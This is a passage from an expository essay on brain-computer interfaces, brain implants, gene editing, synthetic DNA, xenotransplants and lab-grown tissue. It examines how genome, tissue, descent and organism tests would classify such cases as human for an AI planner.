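A man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, used a BCI at home almost every day for more than a year. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and calls him T15. He was 45 when he joined the trial in 2023. He could still move his eyes and had limited movement in his neck, but his speech was so slurred that he needed expert interpreters.

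Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the area of T15's brain that controls the muscles of speech. The electrodes are 1.5 millimetres long and detect individual nerve cells firing. Wires run under the scalp to connectors fixed to the skull, and a care partner plugs in the cables each day. Setup takes about 20 minutes, and he can then use the system for up to 19 hours without help.

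When T15 tries to speak, nerve cells near the electrodes fire. The system samples the voltage at each of the 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second. Every 20 milliseconds, it reduces each electrode's samples to two numbers, for a total of 512. One is how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which indicates that nearby cells fired, and the other is the strength of the signal in the relevant range of frequencies.

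These numbers go to the decoder, the software that turns brain signals into words, movements or commands. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound T15 is attempting by assigning a probability to each of the 39 sounds of American English and to silence. The estimates can be ambiguous because sounds such as "p" and "b" need almost the same lip movement. A language model therefore searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for sequences that fit the sounds and make plausible English.

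When T15 finishes a sentence, a large language model scores the best candidates again, and the one with the highest score appears on his screen. With the newest decoder, this typically takes about 1.8 seconds. He can then correct the text by looking at buttons on the screen, rate its accuracy and have a synthetic voice read it aloud. The researchers trained the voice to sound as he did before his illness.

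The same electrodes also control a computer mouse. Every 10 milliseconds, a second decoder estimates how fast and in which direction T15 wants the cursor to move, and a third detects clicks. At first he imagined moving his right hand and squeezing his fist. Later he stopped thinking about his hand and, as he put it, moved the cursor by "intuition".

Software can complete a movement much as a language model completes a sentence. T15's system already does this in a small way when he moves the pointer with his eyes, pulling it towards the centre of any button he looks near. A robotic arm can use the same idea, which engineers call shared control. The user steers the arm towards a cup, and the arm's software works out how to close the fingers around it.

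### Speed and accuracy in recent trials

Speech BCIs have become much faster within a few years. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a review, describes a man with a brainstem stroke whose system produced 15.2 words a minute and got about a quarter of them wrong. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports that one system published in 2023 reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and another published that year reached 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000. Natural conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

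T15's results depend on what he was doing. In formal tests, Card and colleagues asked him to say sentences shown on a screen, so that they could compare the output with the sentences. When he was at home, they had to rely on his ratings of the output, because nobody else knew what he had meant to say.

| Setting | Words per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted sentences, spoken with sound | 30.6 | more than 99% of words |
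| Prompted sentences, mouthed silently | 49.7 | 96.5% of words |
| His own sentences at home | 56 | 53.3% of sentences fully correct |

The newest decoder got at best 99.2% of words right on prompted sentences. At home, T15 corrected a further 12.9% of his sentences on the screen and rated 26.1% as mostly correct, meaning that roughly two thirds or more of the words were right. He rated the other 8% or so as incorrect. He judged strictly, and would mark a sentence down for "cat" if he had meant "cats".

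Before the implant, he communicated at six to seven words a minute, through an interpreter or by typing with a mouse controlled by his head movements. With the BCI he produced 183,060 sentences and kept a full-time job. But these results come from one man, and Card and colleagues don't know how well the system would work for people with other conditions or with electrodes elsewhere in the brain.

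In 2025, two teams, one of which shares members with Card's, published systems that turn brain activity directly into a synthetic voice. This should make conversation more natural, but the user can no longer read a sentence before anyone hears it.

In March 2026 China approved NEO, an implant for people who can't move their hands. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) call it the first invasive BCI approved for clinical use anywhere. NEO's electrodes lie outside the membrane that covers the brain, and it receives power wirelessly. Zhao and Lin report 32 to 36 successful trial cases, all in people with tetraplegia who controlled a robotic limb.

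When T15 used his brain signals to move a cursor and select small squares in a grid, he reached 2.9 bits per second, a score that accounts for both speed and mistakes. With his eye tracker, he reached only 0.8 on the same grid. He did better with the eye tracker when the squares were larger, which may be why he kept using his eyes to select the big buttons in the BCI's own menus.

The number of people living with such implants is hard to estimate. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a magazine feature from some years ago, reported that at least 200,000 people had some kind of neural implant. Only a tiny share of these implants are BCIs that decode speech or movement. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, notes that the groups in published studies are small and sometimes overlap, so adding up the studies would count some people more than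 once. For example, participant T15 appears in at least three papers.

### Devices that send signals into the brain

Deep brain stimulation is the most established way to send signals into the brain. A surgeon places thin electrodes deep inside the brain and connects them to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. The pulses can reduce the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease.

Many stimulators follow a fixed programme, but some also record brain activity. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* describes a woman whose depression began in childhood and had not responded to several antidepressants. Her implant monitored activity in regions associated with her symptoms and stimulated them only when that activity reached a threshold. The German company CorTec claims that a single implant has both delivered stimulation to aid a stroke patient's recovery and let him control a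 computer. Its chief executive said he knew of no earlier case (Alexander, 2026, *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*).

Memory prostheses are at a much earlier stage. They target the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider tells Horgan that Ted Berger's laboratory has created an artificial hippocampus for people who can't form new memories. Her description makes the work sound more complete than it is. In human experiments, researchers have stimulated a living hippocampus with patterns computed from the patient's own brain activity, which is a long way from replacing it.

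Stimulation sometimes changes more than the symptom it is meant to treat. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes a 2006 French study in which 65% of patients saw their marriage or relationship break down within two years of an otherwise successful implant, and 64% wanted to leave their careers. One patient felt like an electronic doll, and another compared himself to RoboCop.

These figures don't prove that the stimulation changed anyone's values. Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania who interviews people with brain implants, suspects that some of the couples had built their relationship around the illness and had little left when it receded. *Embodiment and Estrangement* warns that it is unclear how far studies of deep brain stimulation apply to BCIs that respond to brain activity.

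A decision a person makes under stimulation from a brain implant is still their own, just as it would be under the influence of antidepressants, pain or too little sleep. If a woman leaves her job a year after receiving an implant, a planner has some reason to ask whether she is sure and whether a doctor should check the device's settings, but no reason to attribute the decision to the device.

### How much of the output belongs to the user

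A speech decoder always adds something to what the user is trying to say. Its neural network estimates the probabilities of sounds, and its language model fills the gaps with what people usually say, so a mistake may still read as a fluent sentence. T15 rated the decoded sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct, but a stranger couldn't tell which part was wrong.

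Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) report in *Don't put words in my mouth* that hearing speech can falsely activate a speech BCI. A user watching television might then appear to be talking.

Pittman (2022), in *I think, therefore we are*, suggests that a future BCI containing an AI should label each command as coming from the user, from the user through the AI's filter, or from the AI alone. The third label would help a planner avoid mistaking an automatic action for an order. But existing BCIs, as Pittman recognises, already convert vague signals into definite commands. Nearly everything T15 says would therefore receive the second label, whether the software had supplied a plural or half the sentence. The AI would also have to choose the label, and it could choose the wrong one.

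The planner also cannot simply rely on whether the user felt responsible. Zhao and Lin discuss an interview study in which nine BCI users tended to blame themselves for the machine's mistakes. One said "I got cross with myself", assuming that a wrong command must have come from poor concentration. Someone who takes the blame for the software's errors may also take responsibility for a command that the software generated on its own.

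Approval after the fact is a better standard. If T15 reads a sentence and confirms that it is what he wanted to say, the sentence is his, even if the language model supplied several of the words. People already hold a manager responsible for a letter she signs, even if an assistant drafted it.

A user's approval of a sentence isn't perfect evidence that he meant it. A tired user may accept a fluent sentence that is close enough, and over time the suggestions may influence what he tries to say. It also matters who controls the software. T15's system has a profanity filter, which he can turn on and off. If somebody else controlled it, the system could remove swear words he meant to say.

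For a planner that takes instructions, the size of the problem depends on how errors add up. Suppose the decoder gets each word right with a probability of 97% and the errors are independent. The chance that a 20-word instruction comes out fully correct is

$$0.97^{20}\approx 0.54$$

or 54%. At 99.2% per word it would be 85%.

At 97% accuracy, a 20-word instruction contains 0.6 wrong words on average. Errors are seldom fully independent, since fatigue or an unusual topic can cause several at once, so the average alone doesn't determine how many instructions are fully correct. The share is between 40%, if no instruction has more than one error, and 97%, if the errors all fall in instructions where every word is wrong.

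This also explains much of the gap between T15's test results and his experience at home. His sentences averaged just under 11 words. If every sentence were that long and word errors were independent, getting 53.3% of sentences fully correct would correspond to about 94% accuracy per word. That is clearly worse than 99%, but much closer to it than 53.3% is.

The decoder's error rate makes $e_i(p)$, the effect of a plan on the user, harder to estimate, because the planner is less sure what the user wants. It gives no reason to lower $h(i)$, so it would be a mistake for the planner to respond to the 54% by giving the user's instruction about half the weight of one from a person who speaks aloud. Halving the weight of an instruction to stop the wheelchair also wouldn't help the planner choose correctly, since it would still have to work out whether the user wants to stop.

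The planner should show the user what it has understood and ask for confirmation. If word accuracy is 97% and users press the wrong button 1% of the time, slightly more often than T15 says he did, fewer than 1 in 100 confirmed instructions will be wrong. Of every 1,000 instructions, about 544 come out correct, and the user confirms about 538 of them. The other 456 contain an error, and the user confirms about 5 of those by accident.

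Confirmation takes time and effort that someone with late-stage ALS may not have, and many errors make no difference. A planner that asks about every missing plural would soon become unbearable. A better planner would ask only when a mistake could do real harm, and would act on an urgent "stop" at once.

### Losing an implant

*Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* tells the story of Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy who described herself and her implant as having become one. She had lived with unpredictable seizures since early childhood, apart from a few years in her teens, and one seizure made her fall down a flight of stairs and break her jaw. In November 2010, aged 49, she joined the first human trial of a device made by the Seattle company NeuroVista.

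A surgeon laid a strip with 16 electrodes on the surface of a woman's brain and ran wires to a transmitter in her chest. After the device had recorded about six of her typical seizures, researchers tuned an algorithm to recognise the warning signs. A small external unit showed a red light about 15 minutes before a seizure. This gave her time to take medication, and the seizures stopped. She said she had never before had a self she could trust.

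In 2013 NeuroVista ran out of money, and surgeons removed the device. Years later Leggett still wept when a reporter asked about it. In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) report on interviews with a participant in such a trial over six years. She described a greater capacity to act while she had the implant, and lasting trauma after losing it. They believe hers is the first reported case of its kind and that the removal may have violated her rights. Later papers call her Patient R.

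Leaving the implant in was risky, because there would have been no company to help if a wire had broken or the wound had become infected. The doctors let Leggett keep it for as long as they could. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review of the literature on removing neural implants, notes that some writers regard forced removal as a violation of bodily integrity. It objects that this view overlooks the doctor's duty to avoid unnecessary harm.

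Trial participants usually agree in advance that surgeons will remove the device when the trial ends. Zhao and Lin accept that this consent can be valid when the participant signs, but doubt that it settles whether the device should be removed years later. Nobody can know before the operation what it will be like to depend on the implant. They argue that if the participant is still competent and now wants to keep it, her present wishes should normally carry substantial weight, just as a competent patient can overrule her own advance directive. Their proposal that participants should be able to leave a study without giving up the device seems right, although it helps only if someone agrees to pay for the batteries.

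Retinal implants stimulate the retina to give blind people a limited form of sight. When the maker of the Argus II stopped supporting it, the hardware stayed in users' eyes, but they could no longer count on the company for repairs or replacement parts. They could therefore lose the sight the implant provided without having it surgically removed.

Leggett's attachment to her device doesn't show that such implants generally become part of the user. Hannah Galvin, who joined the same trial at 22, hated hers almost at once. She felt as if someone else were inside her head. The warning light flashed constantly because she was having as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She became depressed and was enormously relieved when surgeons removed the device.

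Classifying this type of implant as part of the person would suit Leggett but insult Galvin, and classifying it as equipment would do the reverse. *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (Cassinadri and Ienca, 2024) therefore examines Patient R's case under theories that allow a mind to include devices and theories that confine it to the brain. As with pacemakers, a planner can count the harm of removal without choosing between these theories, and it matters more that Leggett wanted the device and Galvin didn't.

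### Replacing neurons one at a time

None of these devices replaces a significant part of the brain. T15's electrodes record at 256 points in a brain of roughly a hundred billion neurons. Philosophers have long asked what would happen if devices replaced much more of the brain.

Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron in a woman's brain with a tiny device that receives and sends the same signals at the same times as the neuron did. Her other neurons behave as they would have before, so neither she nor her friends notice a change. The surgeon then replaces the rest one by one until no living neuron remains. According to the gradual-replacement argument, the woman is still there at the end, because no single replacement changes what she does or says, and it seems absurd that one neuron could make the difference between a conscious person and an unconscious machine.

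As it stands, the argument doesn't rule out that the woman's consciousness could fade by steps too small to notice. Similarly, removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

Defenders of the argument reply that fading would be very strange. Halfway through, the woman would describe a sunset as vivid while experiencing only a dim version of it. She would be badly wrong about her own mind even though her reasoning worked normally. That is a fair reason to doubt that consciousness fades, but it isn't proof, because the devices copy the neurons' signals and she would describe the sunset in the same words whether or not she experienced anything.

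Schneider thinks the danger is real. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, raises two possibilities. The first is that microchips can't support consciousness. If so, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it would end the patient's life as a conscious being, even if the body went on talking. Schneider doesn't claim to know that chips are unsuitable, and she told Horgan that she expects tests to settle the question eventually.

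Schneider's second possibility is that the person who remains at the end is conscious but is someone else. Whether this happens depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If a person is essentially a pattern of memories and mental abilities, a faithful replacement preserves that person. If a person is essentially a living brain, replacing too much of it kills them, which Schneider calls "brain drain".

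One of Schneider's objections to the pattern view has less force against gradual replacement. She considers a man who has his mind copied into an android and then gets up from the scanner, still himself and still ill. He and the android have the same pattern, but they can't both be the original man. Gradual replacement leaves only one candidate at each stage, and that candidate follows a continuous path through space and time, a condition Schneider considers adding to the pattern view. Schneider also quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who points out that the body constantly replaces its own molecules, but the new molecules are of the same kind, so this doesn't show that silicon replacements would also preserve the person.

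Schneider would choose slow, biological enhancements to be safe, but might try brain chips if she had a month to live.

These changes barely affect the results of the biological tests. Suppose the woman weighs 70 kg, her brain weighs 1.4 kg and the artificial neurons weigh as much as the tissue they replace. Even if her whole brain counts as artificial at the end, which gives the tissue test its best chance of detecting the change, she is still 98% living tissue and passes at a threshold of 90%. The table adds a second stage, in which surgeons also replace the rest of her body.

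| Test | After the brain | While replacing the rest of the body |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue test, 90% threshold | passes | fails when artificial parts exceed 7 kg |
| Genome test | passes on a blood or skin sample | fails when no cells with her DNA remain |
| Descent test | passes | never fails, because her parents don't change |
| Organism test | unclear | fails at some point, but the test doesn't say where |

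The organism test becomes unclear when the surgeon replaces the last living neurons in the brainstem, which controls breathing. If a living organism needs a living brain, the woman dies at that point, even though she is still breathing and may be talking. If it needs only something that performs the brain's functions, she is alive. Doctors often treat the permanent loss of brain function as death, but they have never had a patient who kept her brain functions after losing her brain tissue.

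If the tissue test applied only to the brain, with a 90% threshold, the woman would stop counting as human once the surgeon had replaced just over a tenth of it. Neither side in the philosophical dispute gives a reason to draw the line there. On the pattern view she hasn't changed at all, and Schneider's worry depends on which parts the surgeon has replaced and on whether chips can support consciousness.

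The woman still counts as human under the unmodified genome, tissue and descent tests after the surgeon has replaced her whole brain. If the gradual-replacement argument is correct, this result is right, though it is based on her blood, body weight and parents. If chips can't support consciousness, the tests give full human status to a body with nobody left to benefit from it.

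## Edited, synthetic and laboratory-grown genetic material

Pacemakers, prosthetic legs and brain electrodes don't change a person's DNA, but biologists can now edit DNA or write it from scratch. If enough editing could move someone outside the human range, the genome test would exclude some living people, as the tissue test does. The genome test can also already include too much, because laboratories grow large amounts of living material that contains human DNA but nobody regards as a person.

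### Correcting one base in a child's liver

DNA consists of two long strands of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds: A, C, G and T. An A on one strand pairs with a T on the other, and a C pairs with a G. The order of the bases determines which proteins a cell can build, and gene editing changes that order at a chosen place.

KJ Muldoon, a baby in Philadelphia, was the first person to receive a gene-editing treatment that doctors had designed for a single patient. He was born with a severe deficiency of CPS1, an enzyme the liver needs to dispose of ammonia, a poisonous product of digesting protein. *Building CRISPR-Based Gene-Editing Platforms for Personalized Medicine* estimates that 1 in 1.3 million people have the deficiency. According to *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, about half the babies with the severe form die in early infancy.

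KJ inherited a faulty copy of the CPS1 gene from each parent. In the copy from his father, position 1,003 of the coding sequence had a T instead of a C. That change created a stop signal, so his cells stopped building the enzyme partway through.

His doctors packed two kinds of RNA into tiny droplets of fat that collect in the liver. One was a guide that matched the faulty stretch of the gene, and the other was a template from which the liver cells built an editing protein. The guide brought the protein to the faulty stretch, where the protein altered the A opposite the faulty T so that the cell treated it as a G. The cell could then replace the T with a C to match.

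*Advances in CRISPR Base Editing* reports that the team went from diagnosis to treatment in about seven months. KJ received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram when he was about seven months old and 0.3 a month later. Within seven weeks of the first infusion, he could tolerate more protein and needed only half as much of the medicine that lowers ammonia. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) adds that he had a third infusion by April 2025 and has since learned to walk and talk. One of his doctors cautions that the treatment "isn't a cure", and a single patient can't show how well the method would work for others.

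The treatment targeted KJ's liver, so he could still pass the faulty T on to his children. In the edited cells, it changed the T to the C that nearly everyone has at that position. This brought their DNA closer to the reference genomes, so by the genome test, parts of his liver became very slightly more typical of a human.

### DNA from a machine

DNA synthesis builds a DNA chain from chemical ingredients instead of altering an existing one. A machine makes short strands by adding one base at a time, and biologists join the strands into longer pieces. *Legally Human?* (Lawrence and Brazier, 2018), a paper on how English law might treat new kinds of beings, dates the first synthesis of a gene to 1972. By 2016 Craig Venter's team had made a bacterium that grows using only synthesised DNA. Its genome has about 531,000 bases, and a human genome is almost 6,000 times as long.

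In the same year, a group of scientists proposed synthesising an entire human genome, but told reporters that they didn't intend to create a synthetic human embryo. Lawrence and Brazier still worry that scientists somewhere may try it once it becomes possible. In June 2025 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, announced £10 million for a five-year Synthetic Human Genome Project. The project aims to make one complete human chromosome, about 2% of the genome.

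The genome test can't detect that DNA is synthetic, because it only compares sequences. If a machine assembled an exact copy of a woman's genome, the copy would be as close to the reference collection as the original. This could be an advantage. Lawrence and Brazier doubt that a person grown from synthesised DNA would count as human under the usual reading of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects "everyone" but never defines "human". The genome test would count that person as human.

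### Eggs from blood and skin

An ordinary human cell has 46 chromosomes, the separate packages that hold its DNA. An egg has 23, and a sperm supplies the other 23. Anyone making an egg from an ordinary cell therefore has to remove half the chromosomes in an orderly way.

In *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026), the Californian company Conception describes turning blood cells into stem cells, which can develop into almost any type of cell, and using these to grow miniature ovaries that contain early eggs. The announcement is the company's own, and *Securing Maternal Identity*, a paper on motherhood in Jewish law, points out that the eggs aren't yet mature enough for fertilisation. Raj (2026), in *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells*, reports that when a woman asked Conception's chief executive whether to hold off on freezing more of her eggs, he told her that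 freezing was probably still a good idea.

A team in Oregon published a different method in 2025. They replaced the nucleus of a donor's egg with the nucleus of a skin cell, which holds that cell's chromosomes. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in much the same way. The Oregon team then used a chemical to make the egg expel half of its chromosomes, and fertilised it with sperm.

Superinteressante's *Cientistas criam óvulos fecundáveis a partir de células da pele humana* reports that researchers made 82 eggs from human skin cells. About 9% developed for five or six days after fertilisation, which is when clinics often transfer an embryo to the womb. All of these embryos had chromosome errors that would have prevented them from becoming healthy babies. One of the researchers, Paula Amato, expects the work to take at least ten years to help any patient, according to Observador's *Cientistas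 avançam no tratamento da infertilidade criando óvulos artificiais* (2025).

If either method eventually works, the resulting child will have an ordinary mixture of human DNA and will pass the genome test like any other child.

### A pig kidney with human genes

Molly Falco, a 58-year-old former chef from New Hampshire, received a kidney from a gene-edited pig on 22 November 2025. It was still working a year later, the longest known case according to HealthDay's *'I'm Amazed Every Day'* (2026). She tires easily and wears a mask in public to avoid infections, but she no longer needs dialysis.

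The biotechnology company eGenesis supplied the pig, which had 69 genetic edits. According to ynet's *הייתי מוכנה לנסות כל דבר* (2026), 59 of them disable viruses hidden in the pig's DNA and three remove markers that provoke immediate rejection. The other seven add human genes that restrain inflammation and the immune response and help the kidney work with human blood clotting.

Falco's hospital has given eGenesis kidneys to six patients since 2024. The first died of a heart condition after 52 days. Tim Andrews, who held the record before Falco, went 271 days without dialysis. Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant* explains that Andrews's pig kidney failed after an infection led doctors to reduce the drugs that suppressed his immune system. He received a human kidney in January 2026. A trial in 33 patients is due to start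 in January 2027.

A planner would identify Falco as human from her blood but as a pig from a sample of her kidney. Her body contains two genomes, as does the body of anyone with a kidney from a human donor, but the genome test is worded as if each body had only one. After a bone marrow transplant, a patient's blood cells carry the donor's DNA. Everyone also carries roughly as many bacterial cells as human cells.

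The test therefore needs a rule for sampling. It can't require every cell to pass, because the bacteria would exclude everyone. If one passing cell were enough, a pig with a few human cells would count as human. Requiring most of the body to pass gives the right answer for Falco, whose new kidney probably weighs a few hundred grams at most, but this brings back part of the tissue test.

The case for counting the kidney as part of its owner is stronger than the case for any of the machines in earlier examples. The kidney repairs itself, draws its energy from her blood and needs no expert to adjust it. Of the signs on Sulmasy's list, the only one it clearly lacks is acceptance by the immune system.

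### The genome test in numbers

A human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, and most cells carry two copies, one from each parent. The table therefore gives each difference as a share of 6.2 billion.

| Difference | Bases | Share of 6.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The base that KJ's doctors corrected | 1 | 0.00000002% |
| Two unrelated people | about 6 million | 0.1% |
| An extra chromosome 21, which causes Down syndrome | about 45 million | 0.7% |
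| A human and a chimpanzee, counting only mismatched bases | about 75 million | 1.2% |
| An extra X chromosome | about 155 million | 2.5% |
| A human and a chimpanzee, also counting stretches that only one of them has | at least 250 million | at least 4% |

KJ's edit is about six million times smaller than the typical genetic difference between two strangers. A threshold low enough to exclude him because of his edit would already exclude practically everyone else. The same would be true for a person with 69 edits, the number eGenesis made in the pig.

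A genetic threshold risks excluding people because of natural variation. A threshold of 0.5% is five times the usual genetic difference between strangers, but it excludes people with Down syndrome if the measure counts additional DNA as a difference. Raising it to 1% would include them but still exclude women with a third X chromosome, who make up about 1 in 1,000 women and mostly never find out they have it.

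A designer can repair the test by counting all differences and setting the threshold at 3%, which includes everyone in these examples and excludes chimpanzees. Another option is to compare only the stretches that both genomes have and ignore extra copies. An extra chromosome 21 then makes almost no difference, because its bases match the reference, and a threshold of 0.5% separates humans from chimpanzees.

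Either version would classify people and chimpanzees correctly today. But the designer already knows that people with Down syndrome are human and chimpanzees aren't, and adjusts the threshold until the test gives those results. Although a laboratory can measure the distance objectively, the cut-off comes from a judgement the designer made without looking at anyone's DNA.

Gervais also considers a test based on the percentage of human DNA. He puts the threshold well above 95%, because humans share at least that much of their DNA with some other species, and objects that a person with artificial limbs would fall below it. But an artificial limb reduces how much of a person's body contains human DNA without changing how much of their DNA is human, so his objection works only against the tissue test.

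### HeLa cells and brain tissue in a dish

In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took a sample from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without asking her permission to use it in research. She died later that year. Her cells, called HeLa, were the first human cells to keep dividing indefinitely in a laboratory, and scientists around the world still grow them.

HeLa cells, which come from a tumour and are grown in flasks, have about 80 chromosomes each. If the genome test counts the extra copies, they fail by a wide margin. But a test that ignores extra chromosomes in order to include people with Down syndrome also includes HeLa cells, since most of their DNA still closely matches the reference genome.

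Counting all differences with a 3% threshold avoids this result, but it doesn't help with cells that have the normal 46 chromosomes, such as those in most brain organoids. Brain organoids are clusters of human brain tissue, typically a few millimetres across, that researchers grow from stem cells to study development and disease. They pass both versions of the genome test, and they also pass the tissue test because all of their tissue is human.

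Some laboratory-grown neurons also respond to their surroundings. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its academic partners reported an experiment with about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on an array of electrodes. The electrodes sent the cells patterns of electrical pulses that encoded the ball's position in a simple version of the video game Pong, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. When the cells missed the ball, they received unpredictable stimulation, and their rallies grew longer within minutes. The team called the cells sentient, but a number of other neuroscientists objected. In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling a computer that contains living human neurons.

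A laboratory flask can hold ten million cells, more than the population of most cities. If a planner gives each cell $h(i)=1$ and counts its growth as a benefit to it, keeping the flask warm could outweigh keeping a hospital open. A planner that assigns the cells no welfare avoids this mistake in its sum, because $e_i(p)$ is then 0. But a rule against killing humans would still forbid a technician from cleaning the flask with bleach.

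The organism test handles these cases much better. Like a donated kidney, a brain organoid or a sheet of neurons that plays Pong is not a whole organism. This doesn't rule out such tissue ever feeling anything, but if a future organoid did, the reason for protecting it couldn't be that it was a whole human.

HeLa might seem harder to classify, because its cells live and reproduce independently of any human body. In 1991 the biologists Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed classing HeLa as a separate species, *Helacyton gartleri*. They pointed to its distinct chromosomes, its ability to keep reproducing, and its habit of invading other laboratory cultures, where it often displaces the original cells. Few biologists have adopted the name.

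The organism test excludes HeLa cells whether or not the proposal is right. If they are organisms, they are single-celled organisms of another species, and if they still belong to *Homo sapiens*, they are detached parts of a woman who died in 1951. Neither is a human organism, so a laboratory can discard a culture without settling the dispute.

### Embryo models

An embryo model is a cluster of stem cells that organises itself into something like an early embryo, without an egg or sperm. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team in Israel described models that resembled a human embryo 14 days after fertilisation. They had several of the right structures in roughly the right places, including the beginnings of a yolk sac.

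An organoid imitates one organ, but the most complete embryo models imitate the entire embryo, so it is much less clear whether such a model is a whole living organism. A model's inability to develop into a baby isn't enough for a planner to rule it out. Many natural embryos can't develop into babies either, and the Oregon embryos, which came from an egg and a sperm, almost certainly couldn't. Similarly, a newborn with a fatal illness is a human organism even though she will never grow up.

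A planner could instead consider how the cells work together now. By this test, a sufficiently accurate model would qualify as a human organism if a natural embryo of the same age does. But people disagree about natural embryos too. An embryo can split into identical twins until about two weeks after fertilisation, so some philosophers deny that it is an individual organism yet. Others hold that it is one from fertilisation. The organism test doesn't settle this disagreement, and a planner that must not kill humans needs an answer before it runs a fertility clinic.

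The law offers little help. British law had no definition of an embryo outside the body when the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978. Lawrence and Brazier note that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 defines one as "a live human embryo", which leaves open what makes an embryo human. Scientists have mostly dealt with embryo models by restricting what anyone may do with them. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, already banned putting a model in a womb, and in 2025 it recommended also banning any attempt to grow one to the point where it might survive as a baby. These restrictions keep the hardest cases from arising as long as people follow them.

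### Who counts as a parent

A child born from a laboratory-made egg would still pass the descent test, although such eggs complicate the idea of a parent. If the company Conception made an egg from a woman's blood and a clinic fertilised it with a man's sperm, the child would have two human parents in the ordinary genetic sense.

The Oregon method involves a third person, the egg donor. The skin cell supplies nearly all of the egg's DNA, but the donor's mitochondria, the structures that provide a cell with energy, contribute about 16,600 bases. That is too few to affect the genome test. People may argue about which woman is the mother, and in Jewish law the answer can affect the child's religious status. The planner doesn't need to know, because both women are human.

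Eggs could also come from men's cells. *Securing Maternal Identity* describes an experiment in which researchers turned cells from a male mouse's tail into working eggs that produced pups. In *Initiation of meiosis from human iPSCs under defined conditions*, Pierson Smela, Adams and colleagues (2025) started meiosis, the type of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, in both male and female human stem cells. They haven't made usable eggs. A child with two genetic fathers would still pass the descent test, as long as the test doesn't require a mother and a father.

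Synthesised DNA is harder to fit into a biological definition of humans. Suppose scientists design a genome on a computer, using sequences from many people, and a machine builds it. They put it into an emptied donor egg, another woman carries the pregnancy, and a girl is born. Nobody can do this yet. The egg donor contributed a cell, the other woman gave birth, and many people supplied the sequences, but none of them is a parent in the usual genetic sense.

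A strict descent test wrongly excludes the girl. If it requires both parents to be human, it also excludes all her descendants, even if their other parent is an ordinary human. If she and each of her descendants had two children with ordinary partners, the tenth generation would include 1,024 people whom the planner counted as non-human because of one ancestor's DNA.

The planner could count as human anyone with at least one human parent, which would include the girl's children but still exclude her. If it instead counted anyone a human gave birth to, the girl would qualify, but a child from an artificial womb might not, even with two ordinary genetic parents. Accepting either criterion would include both the girl and that child. Like the thresholds in the genome test, this rule gives good results because its author anticipated these cases.

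A definition based on descent would also be difficult to apply. A planner can't tell someone's descent by looking at them, and a foundling has no record of her parents. DNA comparison can usually establish parentage, but if a child were made using a synthetic copy of a couple's DNA, the couple could be identified as the parents without ever having heard of the child.

### Descendants far from today's genome

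In the forum exchange about a genetic definition of humans, one participant claimed that in 10,000 years people might share less DNA with us than Neanderthals do. Natural change is far too slow for that. A child has about 70 new mutations, and 10,000 years is about 400 generations, so someone alive then would carry roughly 28,000 mutations that had arisen since our time. That is less than 0.5 per cent of the difference between two strangers today.

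Editing at the present scale wouldn't reach the 0.5% threshold within 10,000 years either. If parents gave every new generation 69 further heritable edits, as many as the kidney-donor pig has, the total after 10,000 years would be 27,600. The threshold is about 31 million changes, which would take some 11 million years at that pace. Future techniques will presumably be faster, and synthesis could in principle produce a very different genome in one step. But nobody knows which combinations of millions of changes a person could survive, or why parents would want them. The 10,000-year claim is speculation about technology that doesn't exist.

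A few edits could still matter a great deal, because the genome test counts bases and not their effects. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that radically enhanced people would be too different to deserve to be called human. Lawrence and Brazier point out that if his view became law, someone might own such a person as property, or destroy her like a dangerous dog.

Lawrence and Brazier answer Agar with two imagined descendants of Lawrence. Zara has abilities Lawrence lacks, thanks to education, better technology and ordinary evolution, while Ava has similar abilities because someone chose them for her with biotechnology. Lawrence and Brazier think it would be nonsense to count Zara as human and not Ava. Their argument shows that the origin of a change shouldn't matter by itself, but it doesn't rule out a change large enough to make someone no longer human, since a person who agreed with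 Agar could reply that neither woman is human.

The genome test would support Lawrence and Brazier's view for a very long time, because even thousands of edits would barely affect the result. The descent test would support it indefinitely, because it includes every later generation of a starting population, however much they change. If the starting population were our fish ancestors, the same test would classify us as fish.

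The biologist Michael Levin, in *The Space Of Possible Minds*, writes that a species that changes "is no longer the same species". But if a species is an individual, as Ghiselin held, it can change and remain the same species, just as a company can replace its staff and products and remain the same company. A lineage can also split, however. If enhanced people had children only with one another for long enough, taxonomists might eventually give them their own species name. Ava's distant descendants would then pass the descent test but fail the organism test, and a planner's designers would have to choose between the tests on non-biological grounds.

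## Extended cognition and tools outside the body

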